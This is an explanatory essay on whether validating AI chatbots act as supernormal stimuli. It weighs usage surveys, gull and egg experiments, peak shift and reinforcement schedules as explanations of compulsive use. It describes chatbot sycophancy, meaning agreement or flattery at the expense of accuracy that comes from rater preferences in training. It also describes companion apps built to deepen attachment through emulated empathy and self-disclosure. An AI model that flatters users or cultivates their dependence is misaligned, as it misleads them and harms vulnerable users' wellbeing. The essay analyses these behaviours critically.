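# Are validating chatbots supernormal stimuli? The theory and the evidence on compulsive use

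## Validating chatbots, compulsive use and the terms of the debate

Some people keep talking to AI chatbots after they have decided to cut down, or while the conversations harm their sleep, work or friendships. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is based on *validation*, which means approving of a user's feelings, opinions or actions. Most chatbots tend to do this, so someone who describes a quarrel, a plan or a bad mood will usually get sympathy or praise, at any hour. Some writers argue that chatbots validate more steadily than people ever do, and that this makes them a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial, exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue the response evolved for. For example, a bird may leave its own egg to sit on a larger painted one. Whether steady approval explains why some users have trouble stopping depends on who uses chatbots, what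 they use them for, and what counts as trouble.

### General assistants and companion apps

Companies sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for answering questions, writing and work. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbot products sold for friendship, romance or role-play. Their users talk to a character that is either ready-made or designed by the user. Replika charges extra for some relationship settings, including "partner" and "spouse", according to *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a May 2025 feature in Scientific American.

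General assistants have by far the larger audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Gemini gained 350 million users in a year to pass one billion. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found a higher figure in their own poll, with 65% of adults having used a language model in the past week. The figure evidently depends on who asks and how, but both polls show use rising. Time spent is also rising. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected 36 billion hours on generative AI apps worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from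 17.2 billion a year before.

Figures for companion apps are older and rougher. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, an investor research report, puts Character.AI at about 20 million monthly users in early 2024 and Replika at about 2 million. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) reports that the data firm Appfigures counted 220 million downloads from the Apple and Google stores by July 2025. Scientific American gives more than half a billion downloads, including those of the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, but only tens of millions of monthly users. Download counts overstate use because they include people who tried an app once and left.

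Much emotional use of chatbots takes place on general assistants, so counting only companion app users would understate it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which reports a May 2026 survey by Elon University, classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This group included anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the previous six months, and amusement was the most common purpose, at 66%. About 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% had turned to one when lonely, or roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users. Of the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI. Respondents could name several products, so the figures do not show which ones they used for emotional conversations, but companion apps alone cannot account for all of this use. In the same group, 55% agreed that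 AI validates their feelings, and 35% found that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

Other surveys use different definitions. A study covered in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as have almost half of those in severe distress. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys with figures ranging from 24% to 48.7% of users. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, as reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

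Signs of strong attachment are rare relative to these numbers. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the figure. The estimate comes from the company's own classifiers and predates the latest user count. If the rate still held, 0.15% of 1.2 billion would be 1.8 million people. That is a large number of people, but such a small share of users is hard to explain by validation alone, since chatbots offer approval to practically everyone who uses them.

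### Why chatbots validate

Validation is partly a by-product of training. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer refines it with human judgements. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. Raters tend to prefer agreement, so agreeable replies score higher. Even a weak preference can affect training. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two replies. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, agreement adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, to a reply's score, and training pushes the chatbot to agree even when the user is wrong. Raters also don't see what happens after a reply.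 A person comparing two answers to a message about a quarrel cannot see whether the writer made peace the next day or was still asking the chatbot about it a month later, so those outcomes don't affect the score. Developers now add other signals, including grades from AI models and written rules against flattery, but they still use human preferences.

The same pressure can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Validation is not always sycophantic. Telling someone who has nursed a sick parent all week that it sounds exhausting is accurate validation, but praising their reckless plan to resign tomorrow as brilliant is also sycophancy. Companion apps validate by design as well as through training. According to Scientific American, their makers have them show empathy by agreeing with users, recalling earlier conversations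 and asking questions. Users also shape how their chatbots behave, and in the Elon survey 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them.

### From heavy use to addiction

Writers often use half a dozen terms interchangeably for heavy chatbot users, and this causes much of the disagreement.

*Heavy use* refers only to the amount of use. A programmer who keeps a chatbot open through eight hours of paid work but never thinks about it on days off is a heavy user with no problem to treat. There is no agreed threshold for heavy use, though even daily use may be unusual for companion apps. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of these apps, only 15% logged on every day. A *habit* is behaviour that a familiar cue sets off with little thought. Someone may open a chatbot every night on getting into bed, but not mind reading a book instead when the phone is charging in the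 kitchen.

*Dependence* adds a felt need. In a May 2026 review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu describes it as psychological reliance on chatbots, with frequent use but not necessarily any loss of control or clear impairment. One person in the Elon survey, isolated by ill health, wrote "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs". That is dependence, but it may also be sensible given the person's alternatives.

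*Compulsive use* is use that continues even though the person has tried to limit it or is being harmed by it. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all modelled on one idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. This harm makes the case compulsive use, even though two hours a day is not extraordinary. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly figures and dropped love as a theme, and he gradually improved over the next ten days.

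*Behavioural addiction* means losing control over an activity that doesn't involve a drug, with lasting harm or impairment. The man with the five lovers probably doesn't meet this definition, since his trouble eased within days of a change of characters. A clearer example would be someone who has spent most nights for a year with a chatbot character, lost a job over it, and deleted and reinstalled the app a dozen times.

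The published definitions are less tidy than this. Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. But in the same review, problematic use requires impairment or distress, while dependence can exist without clear impairment, so it is hard to see why dependence should always be more severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emotional dependence much more strictly, as involving craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and self-deception. Diel and colleagues group attachment, dependence and problematic use under one heading, "AI dependence", which covers 36 of their 119 articles. Partly because definitions vary, so do the estimates. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 32.7% showed "addictive patterns", more than two hundred times OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for heightened attachment. The two figures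 measure different things in different populations, and neither is a rate of addiction as defined above.

### Six components and two manuals

Most studies of chatbot addiction borrow their criteria from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who proposed in 2005 that all addictions, with or without a drug, share six components. *Salience* means that the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour. *Mood modification* is using the activity to change how one feels, for instance to calm down after an argument. *Tolerance* is needing more of the activity to get the same effect, as when a user who once felt better after ten minutes of sympathy now needs an hour. *Withdrawal* is distress or other symptoms that appear when use stops and fade with time or renewed use. *Conflict* can be with other people, with work or study, or within a user who wants to stop but does not. *Relapse* is returning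 to the old pattern after a period of control.

Researchers turn Griffiths's six components of addiction into questionnaire items and add up the answers. Vasiliu found at least seven such questionnaires for chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. Griffiths meant the six components to occur together, but two or three of them can be enough to raise the total score. Critics also object that salience and mood modification are as typical of a keen amateur musician as of an addict.

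Psychiatry's two main diagnostic manuals are more cautious. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5, in its current revision, recognises one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder, and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority of gaming over other activities, and continuation despite harm, normally over at least twelve months. It does not require tolerance or withdrawal. Neither manual contains a chatbot disorder, as Vasiliu confirmed in May 2026. The omission is weak evidence against such a disorder, because the revised DSM-5 appeared and ICD-11 took effect in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. ICD-11 also has a residual category for other addictive behaviours, which a clinician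 could apply to a severe case today. The manuals do provide a standard of proof. Gaming disorder was included after years of clinical and survey research, while Vasiliu describes the chatbot evidence so far as limited and mostly cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned people only once and so could not tell whether chatbot use or distress came first.

### Liking and wanting

Neuroscientists also distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson of the University of Michigan showed that one can occur without the other. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still made the facial movements of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues, yet they would not go and get food. Conversely, people with an addiction tend to crave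 a drug that they no longer much enjoy.

The distinction between liking and wanting matters for chatbots because the easiest evidence to collect is about liking. When a rater prefers the more flattering of two replies, this shows that the rater likes flattery, but not whether the same person will open the app after resolving not to. Compulsive use is a matter of wanting. Raters' preference for agreement therefore explains why chatbots validate, but it cannot by itself explain why some people fail to stop using them.

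### Four views of compulsive use

Proponents of the supernormal-stimulus view hold that chatbots give stronger and steadier approval than people do, and so overstimulate a need for approval that evolved when it was harder to get. Others attribute compulsive use to unpredictable rewards. In their view, most replies are ordinary but an occasional one is moving or delightful, so users keep writing in the hope of another, much as gamblers keep playing a slot machine. A rival explanation is that chatbots answer within seconds at any hour, which leaves no time for an urge to fade. Sceptics attribute most heavy use to usefulness, enthusiasm, or loneliness that predates the app, rather than to addiction.

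The first three accounts propose different causes of compulsive use, so they imply different design changes. If approval is the cause, a less approving chatbot should be less compelling even when it answers just as fast, and experiments that vary a model's sycophancy can test this. If availability is the cause, a delay or a daily limit should help however warm the replies are. The unpredictable-reward account is hard to reconcile with the other two, because it attributes compulsive use to uneven replies rather than dependable ones. Vasiliu contrasts the unpredictable feedback of social media with the guaranteed, immediate responses of chatbots, which weakens the slot-machine comparison. However, Scientific American reports that some companion apps insert a random delay before replying, which would reintroduce unpredictability.

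Sceptics disagree with the other camps about whether there is much to explain. They can accept that a small number of people use chatbots compulsively, and even that approval keeps them doing so, while denying that this describes the ordinary heavy user. The dispute is over whether users develop tolerance, needing more conversation for the same comfort; whether stopping causes withdrawal symptoms or only mild regret at losing something useful; and whether the harm came before or after the heavy use.

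## The view that validating chatbots are supernormal stimuli

The term *supernormal stimulus* comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his students made crude dummies of eggs, beaks and rival fish, and changed them one feature at a time to see which features an animal responded to. Some dummies drew a stronger response than the real thing. People who write about chatbots usually cover these experiments in a sentence or two, which makes the effect sound larger and better understood than it is.

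### Gull chicks and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck described how chicks responded to a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The model that drew the most pecks was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, and it looked nothing like a gull.

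Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did so with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that none had ever seen a parent, and showed them three models one at a time. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the striped rod an average of 21.7 times, a flat card head in profile 17.1 times, and a card head drawn from below 16.2 times. They pecked the rod about 27% more than the profile head, but they still pecked that head a great deal, and they never had to choose between the two.

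Ross-Smith included the view from below because Tinbergen and Perdeck had used it to explain the rod's success. They reasoned that the red spot looks long and thin to a chick crouching in the nest and looking up at its parent's bill. But the head drawn from below did no better than the profile, as it should have if they were right.

To find out what made the rod effective, Ross-Smith added its features one at a time to the card head and tested 22 chicks. Thinning or lengthening the bill made little difference (10.5 and 11.0 pecks, against 10.4 for the plain head). A red bill drew 13.9 pecks, a gain that could be due to chance, and three white stripes drew 17.1. The complete rod drew 20.9. The four separate gains sum to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5, so the features' effects seem to be additive.

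She then gave 22 chicks heads with three of the four features, and the earlier pattern did not hold. The plain head now drew 20.1 pecks, nearly twice as many as before and not significantly fewer than the rod's 22.0. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many striking models in one session made the chicks peck more in general. If so, the size of a supernormal effect depends partly on what else the animal has just seen.

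No gull in this group has a white-striped bill, so the stripes need another explanation. Ross-Smith favors the idea that they make the rod resemble food. Parents feed very young chicks ragworms and other soft prey, which can be thin, reddish and segmented. Earlier researchers had also noticed that ring-billed gull chicks peep at model heads but peck at rods in near silence, as they might at food. She could not rule out that stripes just excite a chick's nervous system. But if the food explanation is right, textbooks have for decades described this famous supernormal stimulus as an exaggerated beak when it is really an exaggerated worm. Researchers could misidentify the natural cue behind the appeal of chatbots in the same way.

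### The correction in Tinbergen's data

Tinbergen left the original data sheets and models from another of his gull experiments, on the colour of the spot, at Leiden University, where the biologist Carel ten Cate later obtained them. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate gradually noticed discrepancies between the sheets and what Tinbergen had published.

In the data Tinbergen published in 1948, chicks shown yellow-billed models with patches of different colours pecked more at a black patch than a red one, although the usual account is that they pecked most at red. Tinbergen thought this was because he had presented the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to allow for it. Over the years he stopped mentioning the correction and came to describe an experiment in which chicks saw every model equally often. *Tinbergen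 revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that he never ran that experiment. *Gulled?*, a post on ten Cate's findings from the blog Acronym Required, compares the successive retellings to a game of Chinese whispers.

Ten Cate and his students then ran both versions with replicas of the old models. Red did not rank first when they showed it more often than the other colours, but it did when they showed all the models equally often. The ranking of the other colours was the same in both versions. Tinbergen's guess was correct, but his later readers could not have known it was a guess.

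This episode concerns the colour of a natural-looking spot, and the evidence for the red rod is separate, so the episode weakens the supernormal-stimulus idea less than it might seem to. The replication also found that the chicks' interest in the red-patched model fell disproportionately when they saw it more often, so even a favourite cue can lose its effect through repetition. Studies of tolerance would need to test whether a chatbot's approval wears off in the same way.

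### Oversized eggs

Experiments with eggs come closer to the claim about chatbots, because the bird can choose between its own eggs and a fake. In *Irresistible by Design*, the education researcher Mishra describes how an oystercatcher, which lays small, speckled eggs, would ignore them in favour of a plaster egg as big as itself. Small songbirds that lay pale blue, grey-dappled eggs preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

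Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied the question more systematically. He decorated about two hundred dummy eggs with different patterns, also made glass, square and giant ones, and took them to a gull colony, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. His group spent twelve breeding seasons on herring gulls between 1951 and 1974, according to *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, a French overview of the work. In a typical trial, the observers put two dummies on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. Gulls tended to take the larger egg and favoured heavily speckled ones.

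These responses harm the animal, since a bird sitting on a plaster egg is not warming its own. Animals make similar mistakes outside experiments. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian beetle were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown glass and raised dimples resemble a very large female. Cuckoo chicks may exploit the same weakness. Ross-Smith cites evidence that their large, colourful mouths and intense begging stimulate foster parents more than the parents' own young do, although not every study supports this.

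### Two explanations of the effect

Staddon (1975) argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that animals respond to supernormal stimuli because natural selection penalised responding too weakly, while nothing in nature penalised a preference for extremes. Suppose that a gull's eggs range from 65 to 80 millimetres in length. A gull that neglects the largest ones will lose some of its healthiest chicks, but a gull whose interest keeps rising past 80 millimetres loses nothing, because no nest contains a 120-millimetre egg. Selection therefore puts no upper limit on the preference.

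In practice, the response may not keep rising along every dimension. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the striped rod, pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at both 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12. Staddon's argument also depends on the extreme stimulus being absent from nature, which is doubtful for human approval. People have always had to deal with flatterers, seducers and swindlers, who offer more approval than a friend would. Anyone who found exaggerated praise irresistible would have been harmed by it long before chatbots existed, much as birds are harmed when a cuckoo chick's open mouth prompts them to feed it. Selection or experience may therefore have given people some resistance to flattery, a resistance that gulls have never needed against giant eggs.

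The other explanation is *peak shift*. When an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from a similar unrewarded one, it often responds most to a stimulus that exaggerates how the rewarded one differs from the unrewarded one. For example, pigeons that get food for pecking at a greenish light, but not at a slightly yellower one, will peck hardest at an even greener light.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that warmth can be scored on a scale, and that a child has learned that remarks at 10 come with real affection while merely polite remarks, at 8, lead nowhere. What the child learns about each remark spreads to similar ones. The attraction to 10 fades with distance as exp(−(x − 10)²/18), and the indifference learned at 8 subtracts a smaller curve of the same width. The overall response to a remark of warmth x is then

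f(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/18) − 0.6 exp(−(x − 8)²/18).

| Warmth (x) | Attraction learned at 10 | Indifference learned at 8 | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 11.2 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

At a warmth of 10, the attraction has levelled off but the indifference is still falling, so a little more warmth raises the total response. The response peaks near 11.2, where the two effects balance: (x − 10) exp((2x − 18)/9) = 0.6(x − 8). Beyond about 12.4 it is weaker than at the original 10, and by 16 it is a fifth of its peak. The exact figures depend on the assumed width of the curves. Wider curves move the peak further out, but with these weights it can never pass 13.

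The two explanations imply different things about extreme validation. If Staddon's account applies to approval, more praise should always make a chatbot more compelling, or at least no less so. If peak shift applies, a chatbot slightly warmer than a kind friend should be the most compelling, and one that calls every idea brilliant should be less compelling than the friend. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving people versions of one chatbot at five or six levels of warmth, provided the top level is extreme enough. Comparing only two levels could not do this, because both explanations allow appeal to rise with warmth at first.

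In the Elon University survey, about a third of companion users sometimes found their chatbot too agreeable. This weakly supports peak shift, but it is evidence about liking rather than wanting.

### From animals to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett did most to extend the idea to human life. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett (2010) wrote that animals meet supernormal stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, whereas people make their own, "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". In her summary of the argument in The Scientist, *Supernormal stimuli*, she traces the problem to instincts for food, sex and territorial protection that developed for life on the savannah. Processed food intensifies flavours that once guided people to nutrients, and television offers faster, more dramatic company than a village could.

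Sweetness is one of her stronger examples because the natural cue is sugar in ripe fruit, the extra sugar in a chocolate bar is easy to measure, and the harm to health is familiar. Atomic bombs are a weaker example because it is much harder to say what the natural cue is, or what it would mean to respond more strongly to the bomb than to that cue.

Barrett thinks recognising a supernormal stimulus is the most important step in resisting it, because people, unlike birds, can then exercise self-control. Recognising one may well help someone who has drifted into a habit of eating crisps, but it offers less to compulsive users, many of whom already know they have a problem and have tried to cut down.

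### The argument about chatbots

Mishra extended Barrett's argument to social media, which her book did not cover. Ordinary conversation gives people approval slowly and vaguely, whereas a social media post can collect fifty visible likes in an hour. He then applied the same reasoning to chatbots and developed it with Warr in *Engineered for Attachment* (Mishra and Warr, 2025).

They consider companion chatbots the most sophisticated supernormal stimuli people have yet encountered, because they offer "unconditional positive regard, endless patience, and perfect attentiveness". They add that AI "doesn't get bored, doesn't reject us, and seems to care", without the friction of a human relationship. For example, someone who tells a friend about the same break-up for the fifth time may get a sigh, and will be expected to listen to the friend's troubles in return, while a chatbot's fifth reply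 is as attentive as its first and the user doesn't have to listen in return. On this account, the natural cue is another person's care, and chatbots exaggerate it by removing everything that normally limits it.

Mishra and Warr take two further ideas from Bakir and McStay's study of Character.AI. *Dishonest anthropomorphism* is design that exploits people's readiness to see human qualities in nonhuman things. *Emulated empathy* is simulated emotional understanding, which can mislead users about what they are talking to. Bakir and McStay also observed that the app appears to use self-disclosure to deepen intimacy and lengthen conversations. People tend to answer a confidence with one of their own, so a character that mentions a private worry encourages the user to share one too. Mishra and Warr conclude that the attachment itself is the product, since companies profit from the time users spend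 and from what they reveal.

Mishra and Warr's explanation is coherent, but their evidence is indirect. They cite press reports about Meta's romantic chatbots, the analysis of Character.AI, and a ranking of how people use generative AI. In the ranking, which draws on thousands of online posts, therapy and companionship rose from second place in 2024 to first in 2025. This shows that people value this kind of conversation, or at least write about it. None of this evidence comes from comparing a more approving chatbot with a less approving one. The qualities they list are also not all forms of validation. Positive regard is, but endless patience is closer to availability, which a search engine also has.

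Mishra describes chatbots as learning, in real time, which conversational patterns keep a person coming back. A stimulus personalised in this way is possible, but chatbots do not generally work like this. A chatbot does adjust to what a user has written, and many store notes from earlier conversations, but the underlying model does not normally change when a user returns. Developers can train a later version on records of what kept people talking, but that process is slower and adapts the model to users in general.

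### Five tests for a chatbot

For the label to be more than a figure of speech, a chatbot should meet the conditions that made the oversized egg so striking:

1. There is a natural cue that people respond to when it comes from other people, and the theory's supporters can name it.
2. The chatbot exaggerates that cue beyond what people normally provide.
3. People respond more strongly to the exaggerated cue than to the natural one.
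4. They choose the chatbot over the natural source when both are available.
5. The choice costs them something, and the chatbot's usefulness does not explain it.

The oystercatcher's plaster egg passes all five tests, but the red rod does not. The rod clearly passes the third, but biologists dispute what the natural cue is, and Ross-Smith's chicks saw the rod and the head separately. Nobody showed that pecking at the rod harmed the chicks. An artificial cue can therefore be supernormal in the textbook sense and still fall well short of what the chatbot argument needs.

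The first test is harder to apply to chatbots than it looks, because "approval" covers a nod, a compliment, agreement in an argument, and the sense that someone has understood. A reply such as "that sounds exhausting" contains no praise, yet it may comfort people more than being told they are wonderful. Supporters of the theory need to choose one of these kinds of approval and say how they would measure it.

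The second test requires comparing chatbots with people. Researchers could send the same hundred messages about quarrels and bad days to a chatbot and to the writers' friends, then count how many replies from each take the writer's side. Surveys in which users report that a chatbot validates their feelings cannot settle this, because they do not measure how often friends do the same. A chatbot can hardly be warmer than some people, such as a doting grandmother who thinks everything her grandson does is marvellous, but it can answer forty messages in one night. In that case, the chatbot exaggerates the amount of approval available rather than its intensity, and the explanation becomes harder to distinguish from the one based on instant availability.

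The third test requires an experimenter to change only the level of approval and to measure wanting rather than liking, for instance by counting how often people return to the chatbot after deciding to stop for the day.

Everyday observations mislead most easily on the fourth test. The oystercatcher had its own eggs beside it, but a person who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning, or who is housebound and has few visitors, often has nobody else to talk to. Heavy use by that person shows only that a chatbot is better than nothing, not that it is more attractive than human company. It would be more informative if someone opened the app when a friend was free and willing to talk, though even then the reason might be privacy or embarrassment. Whether such choices later make human company less satisfying is a separate question.

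The fifth test separates approval from everything else a chatbot provides. Someone who asks for help with a tenancy dispute every evening for a month may also get a lot of sympathy, but might want only the legal help. One way to find out is to remove the sympathy and keep the legal help. If the person uses the chatbot as much as before, approval was not the reason they kept returning.

A chatbot could pass all five tests without causing compulsive use, and its users might do no more than stay up late now and then. The animal experiments, such as the one with an oystercatcher sitting on a plaster egg, test preference. They don't explain why a person who has decided to stop cannot. The theory also has to explain why strong attachment is rare. Mishra and Warr accept that people vary, and mention loneliness, age and personality. That is plausible, but it means that the stimulus explains only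 part of the outcome, and possibly the smaller part.

### Objections to the theory

Critics can reasonably complain that the label can be applied to anything popular after the fact. Podcasts could be called exaggerated campfire talk, and lapdogs exaggerated babies. Barrett's examples range from stuffed animals to atomic bombs, which makes the complaint hard to dismiss. Proponents could answer it by naming the cue and its normal range, then predicting in advance what should happen outside that range, so that the theory could be proved wrong. Mishra and Warr do not make such a prediction. They name several cues at once, which makes it likely that at least one will seem to fit.

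Another objection is that people largely learn to seek approval. Babies respond to smiling faces very early, but people have to learn to value a gold star, a grade or a manager's "good work", and what counts as praise differs between families and cultures. This does not refute the theory, because peak shift works on learned responses. Ross-Smith notes that some biologists regard supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same thing, while others place them on a continuum according to how much they depend on experience. But if the response is learned, its strength should depend on a person's history, and it should fade when the exaggeration goes too far. Supporters would have to give up the claim that everyone is vulnerable by instinct, and validating chatbots would only loosely fit the definition of a supernormal stimulus, which refers to an evolved response.

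Experience can also make a substitute less attractive. Among chicks that had spent time with their parents, Ross-Smith found that the heavier and presumably older ones pecked less at flat card models and more at realistic heads, probably because they had learned what their parents looked like. Incubator chicks, which had no parents to learn from, pecked more at the striped rod as they got older. Older chicks are also better coordinated, which is enough to explain the increase among incubator chicks, so this contrast is weak grounds for conclusions about lonely people and chatbots.

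People also learn that the value of approval depends on who gives it and how freely. Praise from a strict teacher means more than praise from a salesman. Biologists make a similar point about the gull's red spot, which is a reliable sign of good condition partly because its pigment comes from the bird's food, so a sick or badly fed bird cannot easily fake it. A chatbot gives approval freely to nearly everyone. Supporters of the theory think this makes its approval powerful, but it could equally make the approval worth less, in which case unconditional praise is a weaker version of the natural cue rather than an exaggerated one. Mishra and Warr reply that people who understand how chatbots work can still respond emotionally to their encouragement. This is surely true of some people, but nobody can say from first principles how many, or for how long.

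The deepest objection concerns the kind of cue involved. Tinbergen's theory was about *releasers*, simple features such as a red patch that trigger a fixed behaviour through an inborn mechanism. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), Tinbergen was already answering an ornithologist named Rand, who thought the data hardly justified even a working hypothesis that conspicuous body structures served as social signals. Tinbergen agreed that the subject needed more experiments. Ethologists have since largely abandoned the inborn releasing mechanism in its original form. In a 2010 paper on superstimuli in *Philosophical Psychology*, Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing pointed out that writers on human behaviour had kept the word while the theory behind it lost support. They also argued that exploiting the biases of a cultural species differs substantially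 from exploiting those of other animals, which limits how far the concept can explain human behaviour.

A chick needs no context to peck at a stripe, but the effect of a text reply depends on what the words mean to the reader. "You did the right thing" can console someone who has just put down an old dog and would baffle someone who has asked for a recipe. Validation therefore has no scale comparable to the size of an egg in millimetres. Supporters can fairly answer that the cue is something more abstract, such as feeling understood, and that letters and novels show that words can stir strong social emotions. But the bird experiments are then only an analogy. They show that an animal can prefer an artificial extreme to the thing it needs. To find out whether people do the same with approval, researchers need experiments that vary how much a chatbot approves of its users and record whether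 they come back.

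## The view that unpredictable rewards keep people returning to chatbots

Another explanation of compulsive use is that people keep writing to chatbots because the best replies come at unpredictable moments. This explanation also draws on animal experiments, but these measured how long animals persist rather than what they prefer. A pigeon may peck a disc thousands of times for an occasional mouthful of grain and continue long after the grain has stopped, much like a person who cannot leave an app alone.

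### Reinforcement schedules

The psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner published the classic experiments in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). They put hungry pigeons in boxes with a disc to peck and varied the schedule, the rule for which pecks earned food.

Under *continuous reinforcement*, every peck brings food. The bird learns fast and pecks at a moderate, steady rate, but it soon stops pecking once the food stops. On a *fixed-ratio schedule*, food comes after a set number of pecks, such as fifty. The bird pecks quickly but pauses after each meal, and it keeps pecking for longer once the food stops. On a *variable-ratio schedule*, the number changes unpredictably around an average, such as fifty. Any peck might bring food, so the bird pecks fast with hardly a pause, and it usually persists longest without food. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026),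 a paper on rare failures in AI models, stresses that this persistence comes from the schedule, not the kind of reward. That is why people have been able to extend the finding from grain to gambling and then to software.

The result about persistence applies less directly to chatbots than it seems to, because it concerns behavior after rewards end, and a chatbot keeps replying for as long as anyone writes to it. The fast, unbroken pecking while rewards continue is a closer parallel to someone who cannot stop chatting for the night.

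### Prediction error

Neuroscientists explain the pull of uncertain rewards partly through *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Many dopamine neurons fire faster when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. A delightful chatbot reply can be scored as 1 and a dull one as 0. If half the replies are delightful, an experienced user expects 0.5, so each delightful reply produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 95% are delightful, the user expects 0.95, and each delightful reply produces an error of only 0.05.

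| Share of replies that delight | Error on a success | Error on a failure | Dull replies in a row before such a run is less than 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.90 | −0.10 | 44 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 7 |
| 95% | +0.05 | −0.95 | 2 |

The last column shows one reason why irregular rewards lead to persistence. Someone used to a delightful reply one time in ten could sit through forty dull ones before suspecting a change, while someone used to near-constant delight would notice after two.

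Constant rewards also stop being surprising. Suppose that after each reply the user's expectation moves a tenth of the way towards the reward they just received, and call the gap between the two the error. If every reply delights, the error starts at 1 and falls to 0.12 after twenty replies and 0.005 after fifty. If only half of them delight, at random, the errors persist. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of research on animals and humans, makes the same point about dopamine responses, which persist when rewards depend on chance. It compares this with an account in which addictive drugs produce an error that learning cannot cancel.

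However, the gains and losses in the table average out to zero. At 50%, a gain of 0.5 is as common as a loss of 0.5, and at 95%, nineteen gains of 0.05 offset one loss of 0.95. Prediction error alone therefore cannot explain why unpredictable rewards would be more compelling. For the view to hold, uncertainty must also increase wanting, and there is evidence that it does in rats. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, which reviews Berridge and Robinson's theory of wanting, describes experiments in which a cue attracted rats more when food followed it half the time than when food always followed it.

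### The comparison with slot machines

Chatbots give different replies to the same prompt because a language model writes a reply one fragment of text at a time and normally picks each fragment at random, favouring the likelier ones. Many chatbots have a button that requests another reply. The button is a lot like the lever of a slot machine, since pressing it takes no effort and the result arrives in seconds. The comparison is more convincing for role-play and image generation, where quality varies widely. Someone who asks for a portrait of a character they invented may get two bland faces and then a picture better than they had imagined.

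Unpredictable rewards could keep people returning to chatbots even if most replies are good. Slot machines typically pay back 82–90% of the money staked, according to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine*, and some people still play until they have nothing left. An occasional reply that is far better than the rest could likewise keep chatbot users coming back. However, gamblers often keep playing to win back what they have lost, and chatbot users have no obvious equivalent motive, since a dull reply wastes only a few seconds.

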